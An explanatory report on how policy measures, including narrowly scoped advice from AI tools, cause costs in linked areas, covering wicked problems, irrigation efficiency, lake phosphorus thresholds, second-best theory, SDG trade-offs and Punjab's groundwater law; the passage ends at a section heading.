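# How narrow AI policy advice can cause costs in linked policy areas

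## What makes a policy problem wicked or super wicked?

Governments divide their work into policy areas such as agriculture, water, energy, trade and health, and usually give each one its own ministry, budget and targets. But rivers, prices and households are affected by several policy areas at once, so a measure that improves one area can damage another. *Problem interdependence* means that acting on one policy problem changes the state of others. A *narrow fix* is a measure chosen only for its effect on one policy area, and a *linked area* is any other policy area it affects.

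AI tools now give policy advice too, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes an example of how this could go wrong. To address concerns about future food supply, a tool recommends investing in particular technologies and in seeds for a crop that should withstand the expected climate and soil conditions. This may be sound farming advice, but it leaves out the pollutants that collect in waters downstream, the new farming's dependence on oil or plastics, and the farmers who lose their livelihoods and leave the land. Each of these effects may contribute to further environmental damage or social unrest.

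The example is invented. Pilditch names no ministry that took such advice and measures no harm. But it packs together three claims that need separating:

- **Policy problems are linked.** A choice of seed changes rivers, import needs and rural incomes.
- **The damage can be non-linear**, which means out of proportion to the measure that caused it. Doubling the use of a fertiliser might then do far more than double the harm.
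- **AI advice is worse than human advice in this respect.** A tool would have to overlook effects in linked areas more often than a human adviser does, or overlook more serious ones.

The fact that policy problems are linked doesn't mean the damage will be large or disproportionate. It could be a slightly dirtier river that costs a known sum to clean. Even if the damage is sometimes steep, AI may not be especially at fault, since an agronomist in the ministry might have forgotten the same river. Cases of harm from before AI tools can support the claims about links and non-linear damage, but testing the claim about AI requires comparing human and machine advice on the same problem.

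### Tame problems and wicked ones

The usual vocabulary for linked problems comes from urban planning. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that science had developed to deal with "tame" problems, whereas problems of social policy are "wicked". A tame problem has a stable goal and a clear test of success, even if it is technically hard. For example, breeding wheat that survives a given level of salt in the soil may take many years, but the goal is clear and a field trial will show whether the wheat meets it.

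A wicked problem has no agreed formulation, no final test of a solution and no clear end point. Securing the food supply is a plausible example. The agriculture ministry may measure success by tonnes of grain, the health ministry by the number of malnourished children, and a farmers' union by the number of farms still in business. Even a good harvest doesn't secure the supply permanently. Pilditch makes the same point about housing, where the market never stops changing, renters, landowners and developers want different things from it, and the indicators officials use to measure "improvement" may become less accurate over time.

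The word "wicked" misleads some readers into expecting a moral charge. In their list of ten properties, Rittel and Webber were comparing social problems with problems in mathematics and engineering, as Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, point out. In shortened form the properties are these:

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
2. It has no stopping rule.
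3. Its solutions are good or bad, and never true or false.
4. No immediate test and no ultimate test of a solution exists.
5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation", because planners cannot learn by trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, or all the permissible steps towards one.
7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique.
8. Every wicked problem can count as a symptom of another problem.
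9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong.

Most of the properties on this list concern how hard it is to define a problem and agree about it. The fourth, fifth and eighth involve interdependence.

Taken literally, the symptom property (the eighth) concerns a problem's causes. A food shortage may be a symptom of poor soil, and the poor soil a symptom of insecure land tenure. The crop example needs a link in the other direction, in which the remedy for one problem affects another. Hoppe and Turnbull connect the two directions using the work of the systems thinker Russell Ackoff, who in 1974 used the word "mess" for a set of problems that nobody can isolate from their relations to each other. On their reading, Rittel and Webber's symptoms are parts of a mess, and solving one part affects all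 the others. Pilditch also takes the property to mean that solving one aspect of a wicked problem may make another worse. The idea is older than the word "wicked". Hoppe and Turnbull quote the political scientists David Braybrooke and Charles Lindblom, who in 1963 described a policy problem as "a cluster of interlocked problems with interdependent solutions".

Hoppe and Turnbull, for example, cite work that sorts the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals into two nests, each with its own coalition of supporters. The economic nest includes zero hunger, growth and industry, while the environmental nest includes life below water and life on land. The crop plan in Pilditch's example would score well on the economic goals but do damage on the environmental ones, and an official who reports only on hunger would see a success.

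The lack of a final test (the fourth property) matters because effects in linked areas tend to appear late and in statistics that someone else collects. A good harvest in the third year is little evidence of what condition the lake will be in by the fifteenth. Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, use questions with a deadline and a verifiable answer. The organisers grade each forecast with a Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Pilditch reports that the best forecasters, about 1.5 per cent of 14,300 participants, averaged 0.166, while regular forecasters averaged 0.259. Forecasters can use these scores to judge their skill and adjust, but someone who advises on food security gets no score, or one that covers only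 the harvest.

The fifth property is that each attempt at a solution is one-shot. A government that has moved a region onto a new crop cannot go back and repeat the decade with the old one. The farmers who sold their land have left, and the buyers have other plans for it. A mistake in a linked policy area therefore does more harm than the same mistake on a test plot, which the experimenter can clear and replant.

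### What "super wicked" adds

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) added a narrower category in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, with human-caused climate change as its prototype. Super wicked problems have four further features.

*Time is running out.* Losers in ordinary politics can regroup and try again. The campaign for universal health care in the United States failed in 1993 but resumed under President Obama with a different result. Climate change doesn't allow repeated attempts indefinitely, because at some point the damage becomes too great to stop or reverse. Levin and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had roughly ten years, until about 2016, to bring emissions to a peak. They add that the deadline worsens the one-shot difficulty that Rittel and Webber had noted.

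*Those who cause the problem also seek to solve it.* Everybody who campaigns against emissions also produces some. In the figures Levin and colleagues use, American homes generated about 17 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide and passenger vehicles 20 per cent, so there is no separate group of polluters that a law could simply restrain.

*Central authority is weak or missing.* No public body controls all the choices that affect the climate. Action requires coordination among countries, across economic sectors, and across levels of government within each country. For example, some carbon markets are run by the European Union and others by groups of American states and Canadian provinces.

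*Policy discounts the future irrationally.* A smoker cares a great deal whether the next cigarette comes today or tomorrow, but hardly at all whether a cigarette comes in a year or in a year and a day. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would treat these one-day delays alike. The smoker sincerely plans to quit next year, then abandons the plan when next year arrives, and Levin and colleagues see governments doing the same with emission targets. They recommend designing policies that become hard to reverse.

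Pilditch calls interdependence an aspect of super wickedness and cites the 2012 paper for it. The attribution is imprecise, because interdependence is not one of the paper's four features. An earlier chapter of his report correctly lists entanglement with other issues among the wicked properties taken from Rittel and Webber. That chapter gives the super wicked features as the shrinking time left to act, the lack of an authority, the need for help from those who contribute to the problem, and the bias towards the present.

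The connection to the 2012 paper is weak central authority. Suppose the agriculture ministry runs the seed programme, a river agency manages the water, a trade department oversees fuel imports, and nobody can overrule all of them. Each may do its own job well while no one deals with the damage that one sector causes in another. An authority with power over all the sectors could weigh a larger harvest against harm to the river, though it might not do so.

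On Rittel and Webber's account, harm to linked policy areas can arise in something as local as a county's housing plan. If such harm required super wickedness, it would be limited to a few global emergencies with a deadline.

### A label that fits too much

Critics object that if nearly every policy problem is wicked, calling one wicked conveys almost nothing. Levin and colleagues, who use the concept, concede that wicked problems "arguably describe most policy problems". Rittel and Webber already leaned that way in their abstract, where they wrote, without making exceptions, that "policy problems cannot be definitively described".

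In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos find several of the ten criteria so vague that a broad reading makes all societal problems wicked and a narrow reading almost none. They argue that some of the criteria are truisms and that some describe decision-making in general. They also object to how the contrast between wicked and tame problems portrays science. For instance, climate researchers disagree about how to model equilibrium climate sensitivity (the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air). This dispute looks technical, but its outcome has moral and political weight. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, by Newman and Head, uses three cases in which scientific knowledge is central to re-examine the assumption that technical problems are tame and social ones wicked.

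Arrhenius and Roussos also think that Rittel and Webber dismissed social science too early. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 Nobel economics prize for field experiments on ways to relieve poverty, the kind of problem where the 1973 list rules out learning by trial. This is a fair objection to the one-shot property, since a government could try the new seeds in one district first. The pilot would show whether the crop grows and whether farmers like it, but run-off from one district may be too small to harm a lake that the whole country's would ruin. Experiments therefore weaken the one-shot property most for effects that appear at small scale, and some effects on linked areas don't appear at that scale.

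In the crop example, whether fertiliser reaches the lake does not depend on whether philosophers can define "wicked" clearly. But the complaint does undermine the inference from "food security is a wicked problem" to "a narrow fix will therefore do harm elsewhere". Anyone who predicts such harm has to name the linked area and show how the fix would harm it.

Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept of wicked problems outright, on philosophical and practical grounds. They replace it with "problematicity", which they understand as the distance, mainly political, between the people who inquire into a problem. Problematicity is high only when those people maintain wide political distances and so cannot reach even partial answers. In their later conference paper, Hoppe and Turnbull add that problems are judgements people make about situations, and that the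 same cluster of problems may look unstructured now and structured later. This account explains a good deal about why some disputes never end, but less about a polluted lake, because run-off enters the lake whether or not people disagree about it. Hoppe and Turnbull seem to accept this point when they write that, however one divides climate change into sub-problems, "the web of interdependencies remains undeniable".

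Other scholars keep the concept but argue that complex problems vary in how wicked they are. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government summarises one version of this argument in *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021). In *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, Head (2022) questions the habit of sorting problems into simple, complex and wicked. He argues that complex problems are plentiful and that differences in values, economic interests and cultural viewpoint make some much more intractable than others. In an endorsement printed in Head's book, the political scientist B. Guy Peters calls the concept "very commonly used, and abused". *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* treats wicked and tame as different types of difficulty rather than points on a scale. It locates the difference in how people perceive and respond to a problem, so the problem itself is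 neither wicked nor tame.

The most recent attempt at grading is a paper by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco in the journal *Policy and Society* (June 2026). They reviewed 25 influential ways of classifying problems, according to *Beyond ‘wicked problems’* (2026), a summary from TNO, the Dutch research institute where they work. They reduce the classifications to two dimensions. System complexity covers the problem's structure, dynamics and scope, including how many parts it has, how they connect and whether they feed back on one another. Stakeholder divergence covers differences in values, knowledge and power. Combining the two dimensions gives four types of problem, which ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) illustrates with examples from the COVID-19 pandemic.

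| | Stakeholders mostly agree | Stakeholders diverge |
|---|---|---|
| **Manageable system** | Tame complexity: organising local food deliveries in a lockdown | Social dilemma: setting rules for remote work |
| **Many interacting parts** | Complex analytical problem: allocating hospital resources to COVID-19 patients | Complex societal problem: limiting the pandemic's effect on mental health |

The word "wicked" had combined these dimensions, and separating them helps in understanding linked harm. TNO remarks that many earlier schemes concentrate on disagreement among stakeholders and give less weight to the underlying system, but damage to linked areas depends chiefly on that system. In Pilditch's example, everybody might agree that people should eat and that the new seeds are the way to feed them, and the lake would still fill with pollutants. The minister gave the tool what looks like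 a tame complexity, although the real system has many interacting parts. TNO warns that misclassifying a problem can lead to solutions that are too simple for it, as the crop plan would be.

### Deep uncertainty and assumed scope

An adviser can miss an effect in a linked area because nobody could have foreseen it, or because nobody looked.

*Deep uncertainty* means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the causal model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. An insurer pricing car accidents faces ordinary risk, because long records give the odds and everybody agrees that a crash is bad. A planner asking how a new crop will change a farming region over thirty years may face deep uncertainty. Agronomists and sociologists may disagree about what makes farmers leave, no record gives the odds for a crop that nobody has grown there, and a shrinking farm population is a loss to some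 people and progress to others. Pilditch stresses that some of these uncertainties cannot be resolved and that they compound, since each new piece of information brings doubt about itself and about how it bears on every other piece.

Many effects in linked areas are much less obscure than that. Hydrologists have known for decades that fertiliser washes into lakes, so an answer that omits the lake leaves out something a specialist colleague could have supplied. The *assumed scope* of an AI tool's answer is the set of outcomes, places and span of time that the answer takes into account, whether or not the user knows it. In the crop example, the outcome is food supply, the place is the farmland, and the time span is the period the plan covers. This scope excludes the lake, which is outside the farmland, and the farmers' incomes, which are a separate outcome from food supply.

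Pilditch uses the phrase without defining it, but he says the danger is greatest when the scope is more limited than the user realises. A minister who knows that the tool considered only harvests can send the plan to the river agency before signing it, but one who mistakes the answer for a full assessment has no reason to. In his second invented case, an organisation uses an AI tool for forecasts and frames every prompt within its own remit. The recommendations look well tailored. One of them, based on a mistaken belief that a pandemic is coming, is to isolate, which eventually runs down part of the food stock that depended on trade. The mistaken forecast is a separate fault. Even with a correct forecast, the scope would have been too narrow, because the country would also have needed the traded food in a real pandemic.

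## How does a fix in one policy area cause costs in another?

If a country cuts itself off and then runs short of food it used to import, the cause is easy to find. Many measures do damage in less obvious ways. Six channels are common, and a single measure can work through several.

- *A shared resource.* Two policy areas draw on the same river, land or budget. If a subsidy for electric pumps lets farmers water more rice, the shallow wells of nearby villages may run dry.
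- *Prices.* A measure changes supply or demand, and people it was never meant to affect pay the new price. For example, a rule that petrol must contain ethanol made from maize can make animal feed dearer.
- *Displaced activity, or leakage.* An activity moves, along with its harm, to a place the policy does not cover. A logging ban in one district may send the same crews into the next.
- *Changed behaviour, or rebound.* People use more of a resource because a measure made its use cheaper or more efficient. A commuter whose new car burns half the petrol may move further from work.
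- *Shifted timing.* The activity continues but in a different month. In Indian Punjab, a law that saved groundwater by delaying rice planting also pushed the burning of straw into weeks when smoke lingers.
- *Lost livelihoods.* A measure removes somebody's income. A combine harvester can cut the cost of grain while the labourers it replaces lose the wages they bought grain with.

Some of these are much easier to monitor than others. Statisticians publish food prices every month, but annual totals hide a change of timing, and leakage appears in another district's figures, which the policy's managers have no reason to read. Risk can also move from one group to another. *Getting into the doughnut* (Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger, 2025), a paper on the resilience of the global food system, gives the example of retailers who protect themselves with short, flexible contracts, which let them switch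 suppliers quickly but leave the producers with the risk.

### Water savings that disappear downstream

Irrigation takes about 70 per cent of the fresh water that people extract worldwide, so helping farmers waste less looks like an easy way to leave more for cities and rivers. Governments have spent heavily on this. India's federal government, for example, allocated about US$7.5 billion to irrigation efficiency (Grafton and Williams, 2018).

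A farm's irrigation efficiency is the share of applied water that the crop takes up. Flood irrigation spreads water across the whole field, and a good deal of it soaks past the roots or drains away. A centre pivot (a long arm of sprinklers that turns in a circle) wets the crop more evenly and loses less. Much of the water that the farmer counts as waste seeps into an aquifer or runs back to the river, where somebody else can use it. Hydrologists call this water *return flow*.

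Suppose a farmer diverts 100 units of river water at 60 per cent efficiency. The crop uses 60 units and 40 return to the river. New sprinklers raise efficiency to 80 per cent, so the same crop now needs only 75 units, of which 15 return. The farmer takes 25 units less and gives back 25 less, which leaves people downstream with exactly as much water as before. (Efficiency does save water if the old losses evaporated, or drained somewhere nobody could recover them.)

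A rebound would happen if the farmer kept taking all 100 units, as the water right allows, and used the surplus to grow a second crop. The two crops would use 80 units, only 20 would return, and people downstream would lose 20. A ministry that judges its programme by irrigation efficiency would record the same success whether or not the farmer planted the second crop.

Morrisett, Van Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *The irrigation efficiency trap*, studied irrigation along the Henrys Fork, a tributary of the Snake River in Idaho, where farmers grow potatoes, alfalfa and grain on about 1,000 square kilometres of irrigated land. They interviewed 20 irrigators, traced the spread of centre-pivot sprinklers in aerial and satellite images, and analysed river and canal records from 1978 to 2022. On the Egin Bench, part of this area, the share of irrigated land under centre pivots rose from 22 per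 cent in 1988 to 73 per cent in 2000.

Between 1978–2000 and 2001–2022, the average amount of water that farmers diverted fell by 311 million cubic metres a year, or 23 per cent. Return flow, the water that comes back to the river, fell by 299 million. Net withdrawal, which is diversion minus return flow, therefore barely changed, from 1,052 million cubic metres a year to 1,041 million. The drop in return flow offset about 96 per cent of the cut in diversions, so an official who looked only at diversions would have overstated the saving. Natural flow was also about 15 per cent lower in the later period, so nearly the same net withdrawal took a larger share of the river.

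The Idaho figures are better evidence that sprinklers failed to save water than that they caused new damage. Midsummer return flow dropped by about 11 cubic metres per second. Return flow can keep a river cool and running in dry months, and the Henrys Fork supports a recreational fishery worth about $50 million. But farmers also diverted less in midsummer, and the seasonal pattern of net withdrawal was much the same in both periods. Sprinklers are also not the only possible cause of damage, since groundwater pumping across southern Idaho has depleted the aquifer too. Net withdrawal includes both the water that crops use and the water that leaves the basin underground, so the figure alone cannot show that crops used more. Morrisett and colleagues conclude that they did by considering it alongside other studies of the region.

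The interviews suggest that farmers switched to centre pivots partly because the systems need far less labour. Some irrigators also said the water they saved let them harvest an additional crop. On the Egin Bench, farmers used to irrigate from below by keeping the water table high enough to reach the roots. Around 1980, one of them switched to sprinklers. By the irrigators' account, this lowered the local water table, and the neighbours could no longer irrigate in the old way. They switched too, which lowered return flow further. A farm adviser assessing any one of these conversions would probably have approved it.

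Similar cases have been found outside Idaho. In *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (2018), Grafton, Williams and colleagues conclude that higher efficiency rarely makes more water available to the public. Pérez-Blanco (2021) reports that global reviews of modern irrigation usually find greater water consumption, and calls the belief that it automatically saves water a "zombie idea". In *Does water-saving irrigation truly conserve water?* (2025), Zhao, Zheng and colleagues found that irrigation in an oasis region of Northwest China fell by about 1,013 cubic metres per hectare over 20 years. Farmers then expanded the irrigated area, and the region consumed more water. Less drainage reached the edge of the desert, where groundwater dropped and the vegetation deteriorated.

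*Efficient irrigation and water conservation* (2023) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh that offered some well-owners a subsidy for drip irrigation, which delivers water close to the roots. After three years, they grew more fruit and vegetables, earned higher profits and passed more groundwater to adjacent plots, mostly for cash, than a similar group without the offer. Both groups pumped the same amount of groundwater, so the subsidy saved none. Electricity rationing limits pumping there, so the result might differ where farmers can run their pumps all day.

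It is less certain whether efficiency makes farmers extract more water, an outcome economists call Jevons's paradox. In *Efficiency and Water Use*, Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025) studied two changes of irrigation technology and found no significant evidence of it. They also showed that a common statistical method gives the wrong sign for the effect on withdrawals. The method compares farms that have just adopted a technology with other farms, but when farms adopt at different times, some of those other farms are early adopters still adjusting to the technology.

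This seriously challenges claims about rising withdrawals, but not the argument about return flow. The farmer with the second crop withdraws 100 units before and after the change, and people downstream still lose 20. Lankford, in *Resolving the paradoxes of irrigation efficiency*, likewise accepts that the paradox can occur but sees problems with how people usually state it.

Some of the larger claims are also weaker than they sound. Grafton and Williams say that subsidies in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin may have reduced net stream flows by at least the volume of Sydney Harbour. But they also complain that nobody has fully accounted for return flows in the basin, so it is hard to know whether their estimate is right.

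Atlas of Science's *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*, a summary by three of the scientists behind the 2018 paper, recommends water accounting from the farm to the basin, together with limits on withdrawals. Such limits can work. In Sheridan County, Kansas, five years of pumping restrictions cut the rate of groundwater decline by two-thirds while farms stayed profitable, according to Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Cut Ogallala Water Use*. Where withdrawals are capped, efficient sprinklers can help farmers stay within the limit.

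### How a small increase can do great damage

The rebound on the invented farm is proportional, because each extra unit of water the crops use leaves one unit less downstream. In other systems, a small increase can do far more damage than the same increase did before. The standard example is a lake that receives phosphorus from fertiliser.

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, studied lakes that turn murky and full of algae when they receive too much phosphorus. Their model follows a single quantity, the phosphorus in the water. A version in scaled units, with numbers that serve as an illustration and do not describe any particular lake, is:

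dx/dt = a − 0.42x + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and a is the inflow from outside. The lake loses 0.42x per unit of time, as phosphorus leaves through the outlet or settles on the bottom. The last term is the phosphorus that the mud releases back into the water. It is tiny in a clean lake (about 0.01 when x is 0.1), then rises steeply as x increases, and levels off towards 1. This release is part of a *reinforcing feedback*, in which a change causes more of itself. Phosphorus feeds algae, the dead algae rot and use up the oxygen near the bottom, and mud without oxygen releases more phosphorus.

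The lake settles where gains equal losses. That point depends on the inflow and, for some inflows, on whether the lake started clean or murky.

| Inflow (a) | Phosphorus if the lake starts clean | Phosphorus if the lake starts murky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.84 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 2.00 |
| 0.045 | 0.19 | 2.02 |
| 0.05 | 2.04 | 2.04 |

Suppose the inflow is 0.04 and the lake is clean, with phosphorus at 0.14. Raising the inflow by an eighth, to 0.045, takes phosphorus to 0.19, which is worse but not disastrous. A *threshold* is a level beyond which a system moves to a different state and may not return when the pressure is removed. The lake's threshold is near an inflow of 0.046. At an inflow of 0.05, a quarter above the original, phosphorus ends near 2.04, about fourteen times its original level.

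The government then notices and restores the old inflow of 0.04, but phosphorus falls only to 2.0. Even if every farm in the catchment stopped using fertiliser and the inflow fell to zero, phosphorus would stay near 1.84, because the mud now releases it as fast as the lake loses it.

A slow build-up of phosphorus can bring a lake close to this point with little visible change in the water. At an inflow of 0.04, a clean lake recovers from a sudden pulse of phosphorus, such as from a flood, if the pulse leaves x below about 0.33. At 0.045, the limit falls to about 0.28 and the lake starts closer to it, so the largest pulse it can absorb shrinks from 0.19 to 0.09. Farm soils add to the problem by storing phosphorus for years. According to lecture slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, this build-up in soil raises both the average inflow and its variability, while build-up in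 lake mud makes the clean state less resilient.

Delay makes the damage harder to catch in time. If the inflow jumps from 0.04 to 0.05 and stays there, phosphorus takes about 36 units of model time to climb from 0.14 to 0.33, but only about 14 more to reach 1.0. Cutting the inflow back to 0.04 saves the lake only if it happens during the slow climb. Evaluators checking after 20 units of time would find phosphorus at about 0.24. They might reasonably call that a modest side effect and recommend expanding the farm programme.

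The size and permanence of the damage depend on how quickly the lake loses phosphorus, not just on whether a farm drains into it. If the loss rate in the equation is 0.7 instead of 0.42, the same rise in inflow from 0.04 to 0.05 increases phosphorus by less than a third, and reversing the rise reverses the damage. In this model there is no threshold when the loss rate is above about 0.65. Between 0.5 and 0.65, a murky lake can recover, but only after inflow is cut well below the level that made it murky. Below 0.5, the lake stays murky even if inflow stops completely. Carpenter and colleagues call the corresponding kinds of lake reversible, hysteretic and irreversible. An adviser who warns of irreversible harm therefore needs to know something about the particular lake, such as how quickly it flushes.

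Real lakes do recover slowly. The Resilience Alliance, a research network, describes a case, apparently Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a new wastewater plant cut phosphorus from external sources by 80 per cent in 1973. The deep water still lacked oxygen in 1981 because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. Eight years is too short to show that the damage was permanent, so the case is better evidence of the feedback and the delay than of irreversibility.

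For farm pollution, the soil may be the larger obstacle to a lake's recovery. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports Carpenter's later work on a heavily studied lake, which he concluded would need substantial changes in soil management to recover. The millennium in the title is a projection. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) says its own lake simulations are meant to "explore and illustrate", and simple models can do little more than that.

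Households can also get caught in a reinforcing feedback loop. Paulus and colleagues note that when food prices jump, poor families spend their savings and borrow to eat, which leaves them poorer and more exposed to the next shock. A policy that causes two moderate price rises in quick succession could therefore do more than twice the harm of one that causes a single moderate rise.

### Can improving a part make the whole worse?

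Economists and engineers studied this question long before people asked AI tools for policy advice. Three of their arguments are still often used, and some prove much more than others.

*Sub-optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), by the RAND Corporation economist Charles Hitch, discusses suboptimisation, which means choosing the best option by the standard of one part of an organisation or problem. In one of his examples, large wartime convoys lost a smaller share of their ships to submarines, so an analyst who counted sinkings would recommend them. But ships had to wait for a large convoy to assemble and then crowded the ports when they arrived, so each ship delivered less cargo in a year.

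Let F(q) be the value of the harvest when farmers use q tonnes of fertiliser, and D(q) the damage to the lake. An agriculture ministry that cares only about the harvest will raise q until another tonne adds nothing, so F′(q) = 0. If another tonne would still harm the lake, then D′(q) > 0, and using slightly less fertiliser would reduce the damage with almost no loss of grain. The country would therefore be better off using slightly less fertiliser than the ministry chooses.

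This proves that a better option exists, but not that the fertiliser programme is worse than doing nothing, since the harvest may be worth far more than the lake. Hitch accepted that some suboptimisation is unavoidable, because nobody can analyse everything at once. He wanted analysts to choose their narrow criterion with the wider aim in mind.

*The General Theory of Second Best*, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, shows that an improvement in one part of an economy can lower total welfare. Economic theory lists conditions that an ideally efficient economy would meet, such as each price equalling the full cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something prevents the economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. Meeting more of the conditions does not necessarily make things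 better either.

Suppose a fertiliser company has a monopoly. When it sells Q tonnes, buyers will pay 100 − Q for the last tonne. Each tonne costs 20 to make and does 50 of damage to a lake, but the company does not pay for the damage. The total benefit to buyers and the company, minus the damage to the lake, is 30Q − Q²/2.

| Policy | Tonnes sold | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 40 | 400 |
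| Break up the monopoly only | 80 | −800 |
| Tax the pollution only | 15 | 337.5 |
| Do both | 30 | 450 |

A competition authority would have good reason to end the monopoly, and an environment agency would have good reason to impose a tax of 50 per tonne. The country gains if both reforms happen together, but either one alone makes it worse off. The monopolist's high price had been limiting pollution, so ending the monopoly without a tax doubles sales to 80 tonnes. Imposing the tax without ending the monopoly raises an already high price and cuts sales to 15 tonnes, half the best level of 30.

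The theorem is sound, but it shows only that narrow reforms can backfire. It doesn't show how often they do, so anyone who cites it against a particular reform still needs the figures for that case. If the damage were 5 per tonne instead of 50, for example, breaking up the monopoly would be a clear gain even without the tax.

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) that people are poor at predicting how systems with many feedbacks will behave, and that policies which help in the short run often do harm in the long run. His evidence came largely from computer simulations. In his model of a city, a low-cost housing programme makes conditions worse for the people it should help, because the new homes occupy land that employers might have used and attract more people who need work.

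Forrester showed that a set of plausible assumptions leads to a surprising outcome, which is a good reason to look for the same feedbacks in a real city. But he did not prove a general result, as Lipsey and Lancaster did, and he did not fit the model to any particular city's records. His result depends on how strongly housing attracts newcomers and how scarce land is, so a city with plenty of empty land might build the homes and suffer neither problem.

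### How common are harmful links?

Examples of harm are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a new crop that doesn't harm a river is unlikely to become a case study. Research on the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals is more systematic. The Goals cover subjects from hunger to oceans, and each has targets and indicators that researchers can compare.

In *A Systematic Study of Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Interactions* (2017), Prajal Pradhan and colleagues used official data for 227 countries to calculate a rank correlation for each pair of indicators. The correlation runs from −1 (one always improves as the other worsens) to 1 (they always improve together). They counted a correlation above 0.6 as a synergy and one below −0.6 as a trade-off, and left the rest unclassified. Within a given Goal, synergies outnumbered trade-offs in most countries. Between Goals, ending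 poverty went along with progress on most other Goals, while responsible consumption and production most often involved trade-offs.

These are correlations, so they don't show that progress on one Goal causes progress on another. In a growing economy, school attendance and carbon emissions may rise together even though schools cause few of the emissions. A count of pairs also leaves out the size of each effect, and one ruined fishery may matter more than several slight improvements elsewhere.

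Expert judgement gets closer to causes, but its results depend on the experts. In *A Guide to SDG Interactions*, the International Council for Science (2017) had specialists score links between targets on a scale from −3, where progress on one target cancels another, to +3, where one target is inseparable from another. They started from the Goals on hunger, health, energy and oceans. Of the 316 links they scored, 238 were positive, 66 (about a fifth) were negative and 12 were neutral. The specialists found no fundamentally incompatible targets.

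Links also vary from place to place. Anne Warchold, Pradhan and Jürgen Kropp (2021), in *Variations in sustainable development goal interactions*, found that links between the Goals differ by region and income group. Xutong Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the Goals become less connected as countries develop and then more connected again. An adviser should therefore be wary of assuming that a link measured in a rich country has the same strength, or even the same sign, in a poor one.

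On this evidence, harm in a linked area is common enough to check for but not common enough to assume. Averages over whole Goals are also a poor guide to the effects of a particular measure, because those effects depend heavily on the method used. A country can increase its food supply by using more fertiliser or by losing less grain in storage. Both count as progress on hunger, but only the fertiliser adds phosphorus to lakes.

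## What did single-purpose farm policies do in Punjab and Sri Lanka?

In 2009 the Indian state of Punjab made farmers plant rice later to save groundwater. In 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertiliser. Neither decision involved an AI tool.

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about the *unanticipated* consequences of purposive action, effects that the people acting did not foresee. Later writers mostly called them *unintended* consequences. Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that the new term hid an important difference, because officials often foresee an unwelcome effect and go ahead anyway. A government that dams a valley knows the villagers will lose their homes, even though that is not its aim. Better analysis can prevent harm that nobody anticipated, but it may change nothing if officials expected the harm and accepted it.

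### How Punjab came to depend on groundwater

Rice expanded from 7 per cent of Punjab's cropped area in 1970–71 to 40 per cent in 2019–20, according to *Regulation and Policy Response to Groundwater Preservation in India* (Kishore, Roy and colleagues, 2024). The state gets less than half the national average rainfall, so farmers rely heavily on wells. Two policies still made rice attractive. Public agencies buy more than 90 per cent of the rice from Punjab and neighbouring Haryana at a price announced in advance, which removes most of the risk of growing it. Since 1997, Punjab has also given farmers free electricity for their pumps.

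*Act to Save Groundwater in Punjab* (Singh, 2009) estimates that an electric pump uses about 6 kilowatt-hours of electricity an hour, which would have cost about 24 rupees at the price small factories then paid. A farmer paying that price would stop pumping once another hour added less than 24 rupees to the value of the harvest, but a farmer with free power has reason to continue even if the extra hour adds only one rupee. Indian law also lets landowners pump as much water as they like from beneath their land, so a neighbour may take the water that one farmer leaves in the ground. The average depth to groundwater in Punjab increased from 9.25 metres in 2000–01 to 12.10 metres in 2009–10.

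Charging farmers for water or power would have been the standard remedy. *Restoring Groundwater in Punjab, India's Breadbasket* reports that policymakers long considered the subsidies politically untouchable, and Tiwari (2022), in *The Air Pollution-linked Productivity Impacts of a Groundwater Conservation Policy in India*, thinks farm lobbies in both states make such pricing very unlikely. Punjab instead regulated when farmers could plant.

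Farmers raise rice seedlings in a nursery and then transplant them into a flooded field. In May the monsoon is still weeks away and water evaporates quickly. Singh estimated from field experiments that rice transplanted on 16 May needs 248 centimetres of water in total, including rain, while rice transplanted on 2 July needs 180. Punjab banned transplanting before 10 June through an ordinance in 2008, which became the Punjab Preservation of Subsoil Water Act in 2009. The government later moved the date to 20 June. Offenders risk a fine of 10,000 rupees per hectare, disconnection of their electricity or destruction of the crop. Haryana passed a nearly identical law.

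Farmers largely complied. The share of Punjab's rice transplanted by 15 June fell from 48 per cent in 2007 to about 23 per cent in 2008.

### From later planting to dirtier air

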